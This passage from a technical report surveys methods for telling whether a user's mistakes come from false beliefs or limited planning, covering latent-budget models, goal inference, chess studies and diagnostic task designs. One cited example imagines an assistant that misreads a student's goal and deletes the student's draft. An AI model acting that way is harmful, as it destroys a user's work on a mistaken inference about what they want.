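The simulations and the game needed only a handful of parameters, and Reddy and colleagues say that fitting more would require better ways of constraining the fit than using several tasks and a prior. But a small model can only find errors that its parameters can express. Settings such as engine power and game speed cannot describe a player who confuses the left and right thrusters, and the fit will still return whichever speed comes closest. Before trusting an estimate, the builder can check whether it predicts the user's actions on tasks left out of the fit better than the true dynamics do. If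 it doesn't, the assistant has no grounds for changing the user's input. If it does, the user's errors are at least systematic, although a limit on planning can also produce systematic errors.

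## Estimating how far a user thinks ahead

User B knows that the gate is open one day in ten but takes the short route anyway, because B's planning stops before it reaches the gate. B's internal model is correct, so the assistant needs to estimate B's planning budget, which is the number of steps or amount of search B does before acting. Again, it has to infer this from B's choices alone.

### Why softmax noise is a poor model of limited thinking

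Softmax noise can explain B's mistakes only up to a point, though attributing them to noise is the usual shortcut. At $\beta=0.1$ per minute, a user who plans to the end takes the short route on about 20% of mornings. Lowering $\beta$ raises that share to at most 50%, where the user picks at random, because a softmax chooser never favours the worse of two options. But B, who compares 10 minutes with 14, takes the short route on about 60% of mornings. To explain this with softmax choice and full planning, we would have to assume that B likes something about the short route.

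The two-star maze of Jacob and colleagues, where the agent switches from the orange star to the blue one once the orange one is harder to find, makes the same point without assuming that anyone knows the agent's goal. Under softmax, the odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{orange})}{P(\text{blue})}=e^{\beta(Q_{\text{orange}}-Q_{\text{blue}})}$$

and nothing on the right-hand side differs between the two mazes, since the best paths are as long as before. The first maze requires the orange star to be worth more and the second requires the blue one to be, so no choice of rewards fits both. Some extensions of softmax let $\beta$ depend on the situation. That doesn't help here, because a lower $\beta$ brings the odds closer to even but never reverses them.

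Under softmax, larger mistakes are also rarer than smaller ones, but planning errors often don't follow that pattern. B loses 14 minutes to the gate on an average morning, a large loss, but doesn't foresee it because it lies one step too far ahead.

### The latent inference budget model

Jacob and colleagues replace the noise with a hidden ("latent") budget. At each decision, user $u$ draws a budget $h$ from a distribution $p(h\mid\eta_u)$, where $\eta_u$ stands for settings particular to that user or to a group of similar users. The user runs a search algorithm, stops it when the budget is spent, and chooses an action from the values found so far. An observer sees the action but not the budget, so the probability of the action is a sum over all the budgets the user might have drawn:

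$$\pi(a\mid s)=\sum_{h}p(h\mid\eta_u)\;\pi(a\mid s;R,h)$$

Fitting the model means searching for the rewards $R$ and the settings $\eta_u$ that make the observed actions most probable. This estimates the user's goal and budget together.

Suppose B thinks as far as the gate on some mornings but not on others. B takes the short route with probability 0.2 when thinking that far and 0.6 otherwise. If B takes the short route on half of all mornings, the share $w$ of mornings on which B doesn't think as far as the gate satisfies $0.6w+0.2(1-w)=0.5$, so $w=0.75$.

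The sum looks expensive, because the program seems to need a separate search for every possible budget. It doesn't if the search is an anytime algorithm, one that can stop at any point and still offer an answer. Such an algorithm passes through a series of intermediate results, each computed quickly from the one before, and each good enough to choose an action from. Running separate searches for budgets of 1 to 20 steps would take 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 steps. A single search of 20 steps passes through all the shorter ones on the way, so the program only has to record what the user would have done at each stop. (The formal definition asks for every step to take constant time, which breadth-first search doesn't quite satisfy, since each further step usually adds more positions than the last. The saving holds all the same.)

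### Mazes, colours and chess

Jacob and colleagues tested the model on three tasks. The percentages below are each version's accuracy on held-out data. The rival parameter is softmax noise in the first two tasks, but not in chess.

| Task, and how the fit grouped the data | No search | Fixed budget | Rival parameter | Fitted budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maze: next move, by agent | 5 | 16 | 20 | 44 |
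| Colours: speaker's target, by players' skill | 83.3 | 83.0 | 83.9 | 84.0 |
| Colours: speaker's target, by difficulty | 83.3 | 83.0 | 83.5 | 82.7 |
| Chess: next move, by player's rating | 42.06 | 43.64 | 43.77 | 44.17 |
| Chess: next move, by opponent's rating | 42.06 | 43.64 | 43.84 | 44.17 |
| Chess: next move, by time allowed | 42.06 | 43.64 | 43.61 | 44.15 |

The maze result is the most striking but provides the least evidence about people. The experiment simulated five agents that could look 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in a maze with five exits that gave different rewards. Beyond its limit, each agent relied on a rough guess based on its distance from the exits, ignoring the walls. Fitting the same model that generated the data recovered these limits almost perfectly, while the softmax fit gave all five agents about the same amount of noise. This shows that the fitting works when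 the model is right. The softmax model was also a rather weak comparison. It scored each first step by the reward of the best exit that step could lead to, regardless of distance, so it had little basis for choosing between first steps that led to the same exit.

The colour task used 46,994 rounds of a game played by real people and recorded by another research group. A speaker sees three colour patches and describes one of them so that a listener can pick it out. Speakers adapt to the context, so a patch that most people would call purple becomes "blue" if another patch is purpler. Here the budget counts rounds of reasoning about the other player. With a budget of zero, the speaker uses the plain word for the colour, and with a budget of one, the speaker considers which patch a listener would pick on hearing it. The fitted budget barely beat softmax when the fit grouped games by skill. It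 did worse when the fit grouped them by difficulty, falling behind even a model with no reasoning. The researchers attribute the near-ties to the task, in which a listener who takes every word literally already does well.

Even so, the estimated budgets made sense. The model inferred extra reasoning only in the hardest games. It described the weakest pairs of players as purely literal and the stronger pairs as a mixture. Softmax noise levels showed no such clear pattern.

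For chess, the search algorithm was Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations one position at a time, guided by a neural network trained on about six million human moves. The budget is the number of positions it explores. The rival parameter controls how closely the search follows the network's initial choice of moves. Fitting the budget predicted players' moves slightly more accurately than fitting the rival parameter in all three groupings. In the grouping by player's rating, the lead was 0.4 percentage points, or about 48 of the 12,040 test moves.

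The inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for the game. The rise with time is probably the best evidence that the budget measures thinking, because more time lets any player think more. The other two increases are harder to interpret. The model uses the same learned evaluation of positions for every player, so it can only represent a master who sees at a glance that a position is lost as someone who searches more. And since chess sites tend to pair players of similar strength, the opponent's rating may largely reflect the player's own.

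The chess fit used 50,000 training moves to estimate budgets for groups of players, not for any individual player.

### Goals and half-finished plans

In the model above, the user draws a new budget at every step. People more often make a plan, follow it for a while, and plan again when it runs out. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) simulates agents this way to infer goals from behaviour that includes dead ends.

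The agent draws a budget $\eta$, here the largest number of situations it will examine, from a negative binomial distribution. After each situation, it is inclined to continue with probability $q$, and it stops once it has been inclined to give up $r$ times. With $r=2$ and $q=0.95$, the budget averages 38, and very short and very long searches are both rare. During the search, the agent tends to examine next the situation with the lowest sum of the cost so far and a rough estimate of the remaining cost, but the choice is random, so it sometimes examines a worse-looking situation first. When the budget runs out, the agent follows the path to the last situation it examined, and plans again at the end of that path or as soon as something unexpected happens.

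One short-sighted plan therefore produces a run of bad steps. A softmax model treats each bad step as an independent error, and a long run of independent errors is improbable, so inference with the model attributes a different goal to the agent.

To infer the goal, the observer keeps a set of guesses, each pairing a possible goal with a possible partial plan. When the agent moves, the observer raises the weight of the guesses that predicted the move and lowers the others. From time to time it replaces unlikely guesses with variations on the likely ones. It extends a guessed plan only when the agent reaches the end of it. A softmax observer must compute the value of every situation for every possible goal before it can interpret the first move, which soon becomes impractical. In a maze of doors, keys and gems with about 100,000 situations, the softmax method took an average of 154 seconds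 per step, and the new method took 0.86.

On these simulated mazes, three quarters of the way through the agent's path, the new method ranked the right gem first in 74% of cases. The softmax method did so in 33%, no better than guessing among the three gems, largely because its calculation had not converged. A version of softmax that received the agent's path in advance, which no real assistant could, reached 80%. In a taxi task small enough to solve completely, plain softmax did better than the new method late in the path, 92% against 67%. The new method's clearest practical advantage is therefore that it can run while the user is still acting.

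The stronger evidence against softmax is that its inferences match people's less closely than the new method's do. Eight people watched ten of the agents' paths, six of them with detours or failures, and judged every six steps which gem the agent wanted. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with the new method's and at 0.51 with softmax's. In one of the mazes, softmax continued to favour the yellow gem after the agent had turned back to fetch a second key, because undoing a few actions is not unlikely under a model with noise in every action.

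A pilot with eight people is weak evidence, but Alanqary and colleagues ran a larger comparison with an extended model that adds slips and momentary confusions about the goal, such as stacking "paer" when trying to spell "pear". They used the gem mazes and a task of spelling words with lettered blocks, with 16 designed paths in each. The full model's inferences correlated with people's at 0.87 in the mazes (18 people) and 0.86 with the blocks (27 people). Overall, these correlations were higher than those for softmax or for versions of the model with one type of mistake removed.

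Softmax did slightly better than the full model in mazes where the only mistakes were slips. It also did well on short-sighted plans in the blocks task, which the researchers attribute to the agent only ever having to undo one or two moves, something noise easily explains. Whether a developer needs a model of planning therefore depends on how long users take to notice their mistakes.

These correlations measure how people interpret the mistakes of agents that were not human. There is less evidence that people's own mistakes fit the model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recorded five volunteers doing the two tasks, 30 paths each. Three quarters of the way through each path, their method ranked the right goal first in 79% of cases with the gems and 73% with the blocks.

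A later version of this agent model still limits the search but no longer commits the agent to a single path. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), the agent searches up to a limit $B$ and then chooses by softmax among the values that this partial search produced, which combines the two kinds of error. Simulating an agent for $T$ steps under each of $G$ goals takes computation on the order of $G\times B\times T$, so the limit on the user's search also limits the observer's computation, though it still grows with each goal the assistant has to consider.

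### Budgets that change from moment to moment

Assuming that a person always plans equally far ahead is convenient but probably wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) lets the depth of planning vary with the situation. It fits its model to data from two real-time games, one in which 52 people crossed a road among moving cars and one in which 47 people overtook traffic on a highway. The method first learns one reward and several policies. Each policy adds up that reward over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate for whatever comes after. In the highway game, the policies' planning depths ranged from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. A small network then learns which mixture of these policies best predicts what people do in each situation.

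This correctly predicted 64.7% of actions at the crossing and 71.8% on the highway, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard method that assumes people plan to the end. The inferred depth also correlated with how anxious and how impulsive participants said they were. These gains are much larger than those Jacob and colleagues found in chess, and they are on human data. But a situation-dependent mixture of four policies is more flexible than a single policy, and some of the gain may come from that flexibility and not from measuring how far people look ahead. Nobody observed the participants' planning depth, and Kim and colleagues call their mixture weights a proxy for it.

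Chess gives plainer evidence that people think less when they have less time, because online games record the clock. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) found that players' moves were on average 60 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) worse than the best move when they had more than half their time left, and 136 centipawns worse when they had less than 5% left. They trained two otherwise matching networks to imitate human moves, one with access to the clock and one without. In severe time trouble, the network without the clock played 14.9 centipawns better than the people it was imitating. In positions where players were short of time, people blundered in 11.6% of cases and the network with the clock in 11.4%. When the same network was given the same positions with a false clock showing plenty of time, its blunder rate fell to 9.0%.

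Models of human chess play used to avoid this problem. The best known, the Maia models, were trained without any positions that came after a player first dropped below 30 seconds. *Chessformer* (2026) describes the design of the latest, Maia-3, which treats each of the 64 squares as a unit of input. With time-trouble positions excluded, as Maia-3 does, Dziwniel and Lu's model predicted 57.88% of moves correctly and Maia-3 predicted 57.46%. On all positions, the figures were 56.79% and 55.45%. *Otter* (2026) also uses the remaining time as input, along with the last 20 moves.

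These networks predict moves more accurately than the 44% reported by Jacob and colleagues, though the comparison is rough because the positions differ. However, a player's computation budget can't be read off from them. An assistant can use such a network to predict that the player will probably blunder, but not to tell whether the player failed to look far enough ahead or misjudged what they saw. The reason hardly matters for a sparring partner, but an assistant needs it to choose what kind of help to give.

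*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a chess program whose network was trained on 91 million games to predict the next move and how long a human would think about it. At each position, Allie searches in proportion to the predicted thinking time. In 7,483 online games against 2,412 people, its strength differed from its opponents' by only 49 rating points on average, which corresponds to an expected score of about 57% for the stronger side. The network alone, without search, predicted 55.7% of human moves, against 51.6% for the older Maia. These results support using thinking time as a guide to how strongly to play, but they don't show that the program's search resembles what the human does. They also suggest that estimates based only on actions ignore useful data, since most software could record how long its user took.

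An assistant should also assume a small planning budget when a task is unfamiliar to the user. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025), a model that looks one move ahead matched people slightly better than one that looks three moves ahead. The difference largely disappeared near the end of a game, possibly because fewer moves remained to consider.

A language model may be a poor stand-in for the user when estimating how far the user plans. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) found that the language models it tested searched considerably less deeply than people do in the same board game, where an earlier study put human depth at 4 to 6 plies (single moves by either player), rising with expertise. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) takes a more promising approach, combining foundation models with an explicit planner.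 The system writes a demonstrator's possible intentions as short Python programs and judges each by how well it explains the demonstration, assuming a planner with limited rationality. This avoids a fixed list of goals and keeps the limits on thinking in the planner, where a builder can inspect them.

There is also a cheaper repair, which keeps softmax and adds a charge for effort. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* gives the probability that a user accepts a proposed change as

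$$P(\text{accept})=\sigma\big(\kappa\,[\Delta V-\rho\,g(d)]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\Delta V$ is how much better the user would find the result, $d$ is how far the proposal lies from the present state, and $g$ turns that distance into the burden of checking it. The user's personal settings are $\rho$, the weight of that burden, and $\kappa$, how decisively they respond. A large improvement to a program may lose to a small one because it takes too long to read. This makes difficulty matter, as softmax alone does not, but it describes the cost of evaluating somebody else's proposal, not the depth of the user's own planning, and its authors tested it only in simulations. The designer also has to say in advance what counts as far.

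### What the estimate takes for granted

Every method that infers a budget has to assume which search algorithm the user runs, and a wrong assumption can make the method much less accurate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested this by simulating agents that used a different rule of thumb from the one the observer assumed. In the block task, accuracy fell from 87% to 43% when the agents just counted how many parts of the goal remained. In the maze, where the agents used a better rule than the observer assumed, accuracy rose from 73% to 90%.

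For the same reason, a budget is meaningful only together with its algorithm. Looking 20 steps down a corridor takes a different amount of thought from examining 20 chess positions, so an estimate from one task won't carry over to another. Even within one task, the estimate depends on the guess the user is assumed to make about what lies beyond the last step. B's rough guess for the short route was 10 minutes. If the assistant assumed a guess of 20 minutes instead, a user who stopped before the gate would take the short route on only 35% of mornings, and no mixture of budgets could produce the 50% in the earlier example.

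The second assumption is that the budget stays constant long enough to measure. The chess results show that it falls as time runs out, and Kim and colleagues cite laboratory evidence that time pressure makes planning shallower and that the prospect of a large loss can stop people from exploring a line of action. High stakes may also increase the budget, when people take more care over something important. An assistant that measures a user's budget in a relaxed tutorial should therefore not rely on the figure in an emergency. At a minimum, a builder should record the time available and the time taken, and fit separate distributions for hurried and unhurried use. Memory is a different kind of limit. A user who forgets where things are, like the one Zhu and colleagues model, may plan far ahead but start from a mistaken belief about the situation.

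Finally, these methods assume that the user's internal model is true, as Alanqary and colleagues state explicitly. This is reasonable for chess, where every player knows the rules, but much less so for a person driving an unfamiliar machine. User A, who wrongly believes that the gate is open 95% of the time, takes the short route on 57% of mornings. The budget model fits this record well, but it describes a user who knows the true odds and whose planning stops before the gate on 94% of mornings.

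## Telling the two causes apart from behaviour

A model of limited planning can explain user A's choices, and a model of false beliefs can explain user B's. To decide between the models, an assistant has to compare how probable the user's choices are under each. The ratio of these probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, determines how much the assistant should change its probability for each cause of the mistake.

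A single choice moves the diagnosis hardly at all. Suppose the user is more consistent than in the earlier examples, with $\beta=0.5$ per minute, but picks a route at random on one morning in ten. If the short route looks $d$ minutes faster, the user takes it with probability

$$P(\text{short})=0.9\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.5d}}+0.1\cdot 0.5$$

A compares an expected 11 minutes with 14, so $d=3$ and the probability is 0.9 × 0.818 + 0.05 = 0.786. B compares 10 minutes with 14, so $d=4$ and the probability is 0.9 × 0.881 + 0.05 = 0.843. The ratio of B's probability to A's is 1.07. An assistant that initially considered both causes equally likely would now put B at 52%.

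Watching for longer helps very slowly, because a few mornings will point the other way. If the user is B, the assistant needs about 270 mornings on average before the odds reach 17 to 1. This figure assumes that A is exactly 95% sure the gate is open. If A were certain, A would expect 10 minutes, as B does, and the assistant could never tell them apart by watching.

Now the assistant tells the user that the gate is open one day in ten. A redoes the sum and gets 28 minutes, so $d=-14$. The softmax part falls to about 0.001, and A takes the short route with probability 0.051, nearly all of it from random choices. B already knew the odds and still takes the short route with probability 0.843. If the user then takes the short route, the likelihood ratio is 0.843/0.051, or nearly 17 in favour of B. If the user takes the long route, it is about 6 in favour of A.

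The ratio of 17 depends heavily on how often people choose at random. If they did so on only one morning in fifty, it would be about 80.

### What can go wrong with the message

The message should correct A's odds without affecting B, but it may remind B of the gate. Suppose it makes B think as far as the gate on half of all mornings. B then takes the short route with probability 0.45, and a switch to the long route is evidence for A over B by only 1.7 to 1. If the message makes B think that far every morning, both users respond identically and the assistant learns nothing from their response.

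If A believes the message, staying on the short route would still favour B by about 9:1 in the half-prompted case. If there is an even chance that A dismisses the message, A takes the short route with probability 0.42, and the ratio in favour of B drops from 17:1 to 2:1. A might also believe the message only tentatively and walk to the gate once more to check.

Behaviour on the following mornings helps with some of this. A reminder wears off, so B should gradually return to the short route, while A should keep avoiding it. An assistant that updates its diagnosis after one morning and then stops observing would miss this difference.

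We can't use the message to distinguish B from a user who likes the short route for some other reason. A user who knows the odds, plans to the end of the trip and values walking past the gate at 17 minutes takes the short route with probability 0.79, both before and after hearing the odds.

### Why a longer record is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone does not determine both a person's goals and their biases. For any behaviour and any goal, there is a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the goal is, so the goal fits the behaviour. Watching the same person in more situations doesn't remove the problem, because the planner can be a longer list of what the person does in each.

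Such explanations are among the simplest available by the usual formal measure, the length of the shortest program that produces the explanation, even though they seem contrived. For example, a user who walks the short route every day might want nothing and simply behave this way, might enjoy each step for its own sake and never look further than the next one, or might hate every step and always pick the worst option. Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. A sensible explanation has to add a great deal, such as why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inference needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how well they reason, which observation cannot supply. They add that people often agree about each other's goals and mistakes,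 so people must already share some of these assumptions.

Their theorem is about goals, but a similar problem remains even when the goal is known. B makes the same choices as a user who is certain that the gate is open. The two choose differently only when something changes that affects one but not the other, such as what the user has heard or how far away the gate is.

### Knowing the rules and planning with simpler ones

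Reddy and colleagues concede that their method can have this problem. They write that users may know the true dynamics perfectly but lack the resources to plan with them, and so plan with a simplified model. The estimate would then match the model users plan with but not what they know.

There is good evidence that people do simplify in this way. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, treat a task as a collection of cause-and-effect relationships, for example that a certain block stops you if you walk into it. To plan, a person picks out a subset $c$ of these, which they call a construal, and ignores the rest. The best subset maximises

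$$\mathrm{VOR}(c)=U(\pi_c)-|c|$$

where $\pi_c$ is the best plan for the simplified task, $U(\pi_c)$ is how well this plan does in the real one, and $|c|$ is the number of relationships the person has to keep in mind.

In their first experiment, 161 people moved a dot through twelve mazes with seven blocks each. They could see the whole maze, so nobody lacked information. Afterwards, people rated how aware they had been of each block, and they tended to report noticing the blocks that a good simplifier would include according to the formula. In other versions, the formula predicted which blocks people could remember, and which ones they uncovered when they had to hover over a block to see it. Control groups showed that looking at the same patterns without planning, or following a marked path through them, did not explain the result. The researchers also tested ten rival explanations, including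 the possibility that awareness is just a by-product of searching through moves, and their formula stayed among the two strongest predictors throughout.

A method that estimates false beliefs would infer from these people's behaviour that they thought some of the blocks weren't there. Telling them about the blocks wouldn't help, since they could already see them.

However, the formula predicts that nobody would leave out the gate as B does. If keeping the gate in mind takes as much effort as one minute of walking, leaving it out saves 1 minute of effort and adds 14 minutes to the average trip. Ho and colleagues explain why people ignore details that don't matter, but the gate does matter. They also leave open how people find the right details without first solving the whole problem. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026)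 proposes that people start simulating, look where the simulation is heading, and add objects as they come up. On this account, B leaves out the gate because the simulation stops before reaching it. Stopping early and planning with a simplified model would then be the same error.

The slow game speed fitted in the Lunar Lander study could likewise reflect a lack of time to react rather than a false belief about the forces on the craft. Reddy and colleagues blame the crashes partly on the "relatively fast pace of the game". A player who needs half a second to work out a response will act on a situation that has already changed. In a slower game the delay would matter less and the same key presses would look more sensible, so a search over game speeds would tend to settle on a slow one. The search could not return a delay because that was not among its options.

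A builder could tell the two explanations apart by letting people play in turns, with the craft frozen until they choose their next input. A player who underestimates gravity would still fire the engine too late, whereas a player who was only short of time should begin to land successfully. Slowing the game down wouldn't distinguish them, because both players would improve. The distinction didn't matter for the assistance in the study, which slowed the craft and would have helped either kind of player, but it would matter a great deal for a system meant to teach people the physics.

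### What a wrong assumption costs

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student had a false belief about how long the work takes. An assistant that instead assumes a bias toward immediate rewards may conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night. It might even delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

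They also tested whether a system could avoid assuming a particular bias by training a neural network to imitate however the person planned. Their simulated people moved around grids with rewards in some squares. Some were short-sighted and some misjudged how likely a move was to go astray, so the simulations included both causes discussed in this report. Averaged over all the simulated people, an assistant acting on the goals it inferred would collect 67% of the attainable reward if it assumed a perfect planner, 80% if it assumed softmax choice, and between 85% and 90% with the two ways of learning the planner.

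An assumption about how a person plans can fail much more badly than the averages suggest. Assuming a perfect planner recovered 87% of the reward when the person was one, but 8.5% when the person chose by softmax. Learning the planner avoided such collapses but had its own drawback. When the person planned perfectly, exact planning recovered 98% of the reward and the network only 87%. Shah and colleagues judge that this loss outweighs the gain, and they recommend a middle way between learning everything and assuming one bias. An assistant choosing between A and B could do this by fitting a few explicit models of known errors.

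A rough diagnosis may be good enough for working out what a person wants. Chan and colleagues had their system confuse two kinds of short-sightedness, a cut-off after a certain number of steps and a steep discount on later rewards, and it still inferred goals much better than a system that assumed softmax noise. But people with either kind of short-sightedness need the same sort of help. Mistaking limited computation for a false belief is a worse error for an assistant, because it would keep telling the person something they already know.

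### Fitting both models and comparing them on new tasks

The easiest procedure doesn't interrupt the user and uses data that the assistant may already have. The builder fits one model with an adjustable belief and full planning, and another with true beliefs and an adjustable computation budget. The builder then compares how well each predicts the user's actions on tasks left out of the fit, where a model that merely memorised the training tasks will do badly.

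The held-out tasks have to differ from the rest. More mornings on the same trip would be useless, since a model with a limited budget can reproduce A's behaviour there almost perfectly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a bounded planner that replans after a surprise can also cope with errors in its own model of the environment. Both A and B would turn back on finding the gate shut, so turning back is no evidence for either cause. The comparison can also only choose between the models it includes. Alanqary and colleagues model mistaken goals, plans and actions but leave mistaken beliefs to other work, so their model would have to classify A's mistake as one of those three.

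Shah and colleagues found that a method can predict behaviour well on new tasks from a wrong account of the person, so relying on prediction alone is risky. One version of their method learned the planner and the goals together from scratch, without first training the network to plan well. They tested each version on new grids with the same rewards but walls in different places. The version trained from scratch predicted 72% of a perfect planner's actions, while the versions that recovered the goals well predicted 62% to 64%. It also predicted best for every simulated person with a bias and no random noise. But acting on the goals it inferred would have earned less than 3% of the attainable reward.

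Knowing the user's goals beforehand, as on assigned tasks, would have prevented that failure, but a model could still mistake a false belief for a limited computation budget, or the reverse. If one model predicts held-out tasks clearly better than another, that is a reason to prefer it for prediction, but an assistant should have other evidence before it acts on the model's diagnosis.

### Tasks that change the depth but not the rules

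A better comparison uses tasks in which the two causes lead to different actions. For example, a second trip could have the same travel times and a gate that is also open one day in ten, but with the gate close enough to the start for B's planning to reach it. B now expects 28 minutes and takes the long route, while A still expects 11 and takes the short one. The two trips have the same rules and differ only in how far ahead the traveller must plan.

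The gate can be near or far, and the user may or may not get the message about the odds, which gives four situations. The table shows the probability that each user takes the short route in each situation, with the same $\beta$ and random choices as before. It also includes a user who has both A's false belief and B's short planning, and the user for whom walking past the gate is worth 17 minutes.

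| User | Far gate | Near gate | Far gate, knows odds | Near gate, knows odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: false belief | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B: short planning | 0.84 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| Both errors | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| Likes passing the gate | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

No single column separates all four users. The near gate shows whether the user is B, and the far gate after the message shows whether the user is A. In every column but the last, someone with both errors behaves just like someone who enjoys the walk. An assistant that tried only the near gate or only the message couldn't tell two or three of the users apart. The trips without the message have to come first, because the assistant can't take the odds back once it has given them.

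Chan and colleagues simulate a more lifelike case, in which people cross a small frozen lake with holes, and one move in five slides to the side. In some positions near a hole, a well-informed planner steps away from it, while an over-optimistic one risks falling in to reach the larger reward. In another layout, a short-sighted person takes a small nearby reward, while a full planner goes round the hole to the larger one. A designer could put both situations into a short tutorial.

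Changing only the depth is hard in practice. If the gate is near enough for the user to see whether it is open today, the user also gains information. A deeper task also tends to have more to remember and more chances to slip. And the user may solve a task by habit even if it looks deep to the designer. The comparison assumes that people plan in the same way on similar tasks. Shah and colleagues rely on that assumption too, but they call it a strong one and expect people to have different biases in different tasks. The safest tasks are therefore small variations on the one where the mistake occurred.

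### Reactions to advice

An assistant can also learn about a user from how the user responds to suggestions. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022) describes an assistant that starts out knowing neither the user's goal nor the user's biases. It asks questions like "have you considered doing this?" and updates its estimates of both from what the user does next. Suggestions are most informative when different types of user would respond to them very differently, and the assistant takes this into account when it plans what to suggest. In simulations of planning a day trip and managing a stock of goods, an assistant that inferred biases did better than one that ignored them.

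Their user model has two steps. The user first picks the best action $a$ they can think of, and then switches to the suggested action $a'$ with probability

$$P(a\to a')=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta_2[\hat Q(a')-\hat Q(a)]}}$$

where $\hat Q$ is the user's own estimate of each action's value, errors included. Suppose the assistant asks A and B whether they have considered the long route. With $\beta_2=0.5$, A switches with probability 0.18 and B with probability 0.12. This suggestion is almost useless as a probe, because each user judges it with the same faulty reasoning that led to the short route in the first place. Telling the user the odds works much better because it changes an input to the reasoning of one user and not of the other.

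Real people may read more into a suggestion than this model allows. For example, A might wonder why the assistant proposed a longer route and guess that something is wrong with the gate. De Peuter and Kaski count limited reasoning, a wrong understanding of the problem and missing knowledge all as biases, and the same set of parameters can represent any of them. If an assistant needs to tell A from B, its builder has to give each cause its own parameter, and the assistant then has to choose advice that A and B would respond to differently.

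### Asking the user

The simplest test is to ask a question such as "How often do you think the gate is open?" A answers 95% and B answers 10%. The question carries the same risk as the message, since it may make B think of the gate, but the assistant gets its answer before that affects anything.

People may not plan with the beliefs they report. A rating of how aware someone was of a block is only an indirect measure of their memory of it, and that memory is itself an indirect measure of their planning. Ho and colleagues were cautious about their participants' ratings for this reason, so they added recall tests and the hovering task.

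People who talk while they act provide a fuller record. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, recorded people thinking aloud while playing ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games that come without instructions, so that players have to discover both the rules and the goal. The data cover 144 completed games by 64 people, with 136,876 actions. Liu and colleagues recorded three kinds of error separately:

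| Error | What counts | Recorded | Later corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mechanism | The player accepts a rule that conflicts with how the game works | 15 | 11 |
| Planning | An attempt fails to achieve a goal or subgoal the player has stated | 1,002 | 916 |
| Execution | The input differs from the one the player intended | 136 | 134 |

The figure of about one error in eighty is not a reliable estimate of how many errors false beliefs cause, because the planning category includes any failed attempt, whatever the reason for it. In one example, a player decides to put an orange object in place and then move a yellow one, and finds that moving the yellow object moves the orange one too. Liu and colleagues count this as a planning failure, but the plan was reasonable for someone who didn't know that rule. Players also said 79 times that they did not understand a rule. These statements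 are not in the mechanism count because the players had not accepted a wrong rule. On average, players first showed that they had recognised a rule about 91 actions after it first affected the game, so many attempts in between must have failed for lack of knowledge.

The count of false conclusions also depends on how much people say. Successful runs by AI agents on the same games contain 593 false conclusions, and Liu and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the agents write down their conclusions as explicit claims and people often don't. The rates of correction are high because the data include only games that players finished, which leaves out anyone whose false belief kept them from finishing.

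The recordings are most useful for showing how ambiguous actions are without words. A player who keeps pushing the same object may be experimenting, carrying out a solution, or persisting in a false belief. The human players took 37.5% of their actions at least partly to gather information. An assistant that treats every inefficient action as an error will therefore misjudge a lot of deliberate exploration, especially by people new to a task.

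Few assistants will have a researcher on hand to interpret what users say, so a language model would have to do it. Liu and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the transcripts and action records and had it mark when each player first understood each rule. They checked 100 of these marks by hand and accepted 97. They also checked 30 labels describing the purpose of an action and accepted all of them. These checks show that the model was usually right when it found evidence of understanding, but they don't measure how often it missed such evidence. The model also had a correct description of every rule to compare with what the player said, which an assistant in a new situation may not have.

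The study reports no such check for the error labels, so it does not test whether a language model can tell a misconception from a planning failure or a slip. Such a test would need people whose errors have a known cause. An experimenter could give one group a rule sheet with a false rule, another group the correct sheet and very little time, and a third group controls that sometimes misfire. The language model would then have to identify each person's group from their words and actions. Repeating the test without the words would show how much the speech adds.

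## Supplying information to correct a false belief

Once user A accepts the message that the gate is open one day in ten, A expects the short route to take 28 minutes and chooses the long one instead, today and on later mornings, without needing another message.

The correction also helps on other trips. Suppose A has two more destinations beyond the gate, and that avoiding the gate takes 20 minutes for one and 35 for the other. With the true odds, A expects the route through the gate to take 28 minutes, so A goes round on the first trip and walks to the gate on the second. A would get the first trip wrong with the false odds, and a user who had only learned to avoid the gate would get the second wrong. A user who can do the planning can apply one fact about how things work to every later task that depends on it.

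Hiranaka and colleagues make this the formal goal of SENSEI, their system for correcting misconceptions. They want the guidance $u$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{future tasks}}\Big[\text{Regret}\big(\pi(K^{S+}),\,\pi(K^{E})\big)\Big]$$

Here $K^E$ is an expert's knowledge, $K^{S+}$ is the user's knowledge after the guidance, and $\pi(K)$ is the behaviour of someone who plans rationally with knowledge $K$. The regret is how much worse the user does than the expert. Measuring it directly would take many interventions and a long follow-up, so SENSEI instead tries to remove every difference between the user's knowledge and the expert's. A rational user whose knowledge matches the expert's has no regret. But this objective counts all differences equally, even though some affect the user's behaviour much more than others.

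### Finding the faulty piece of knowledge

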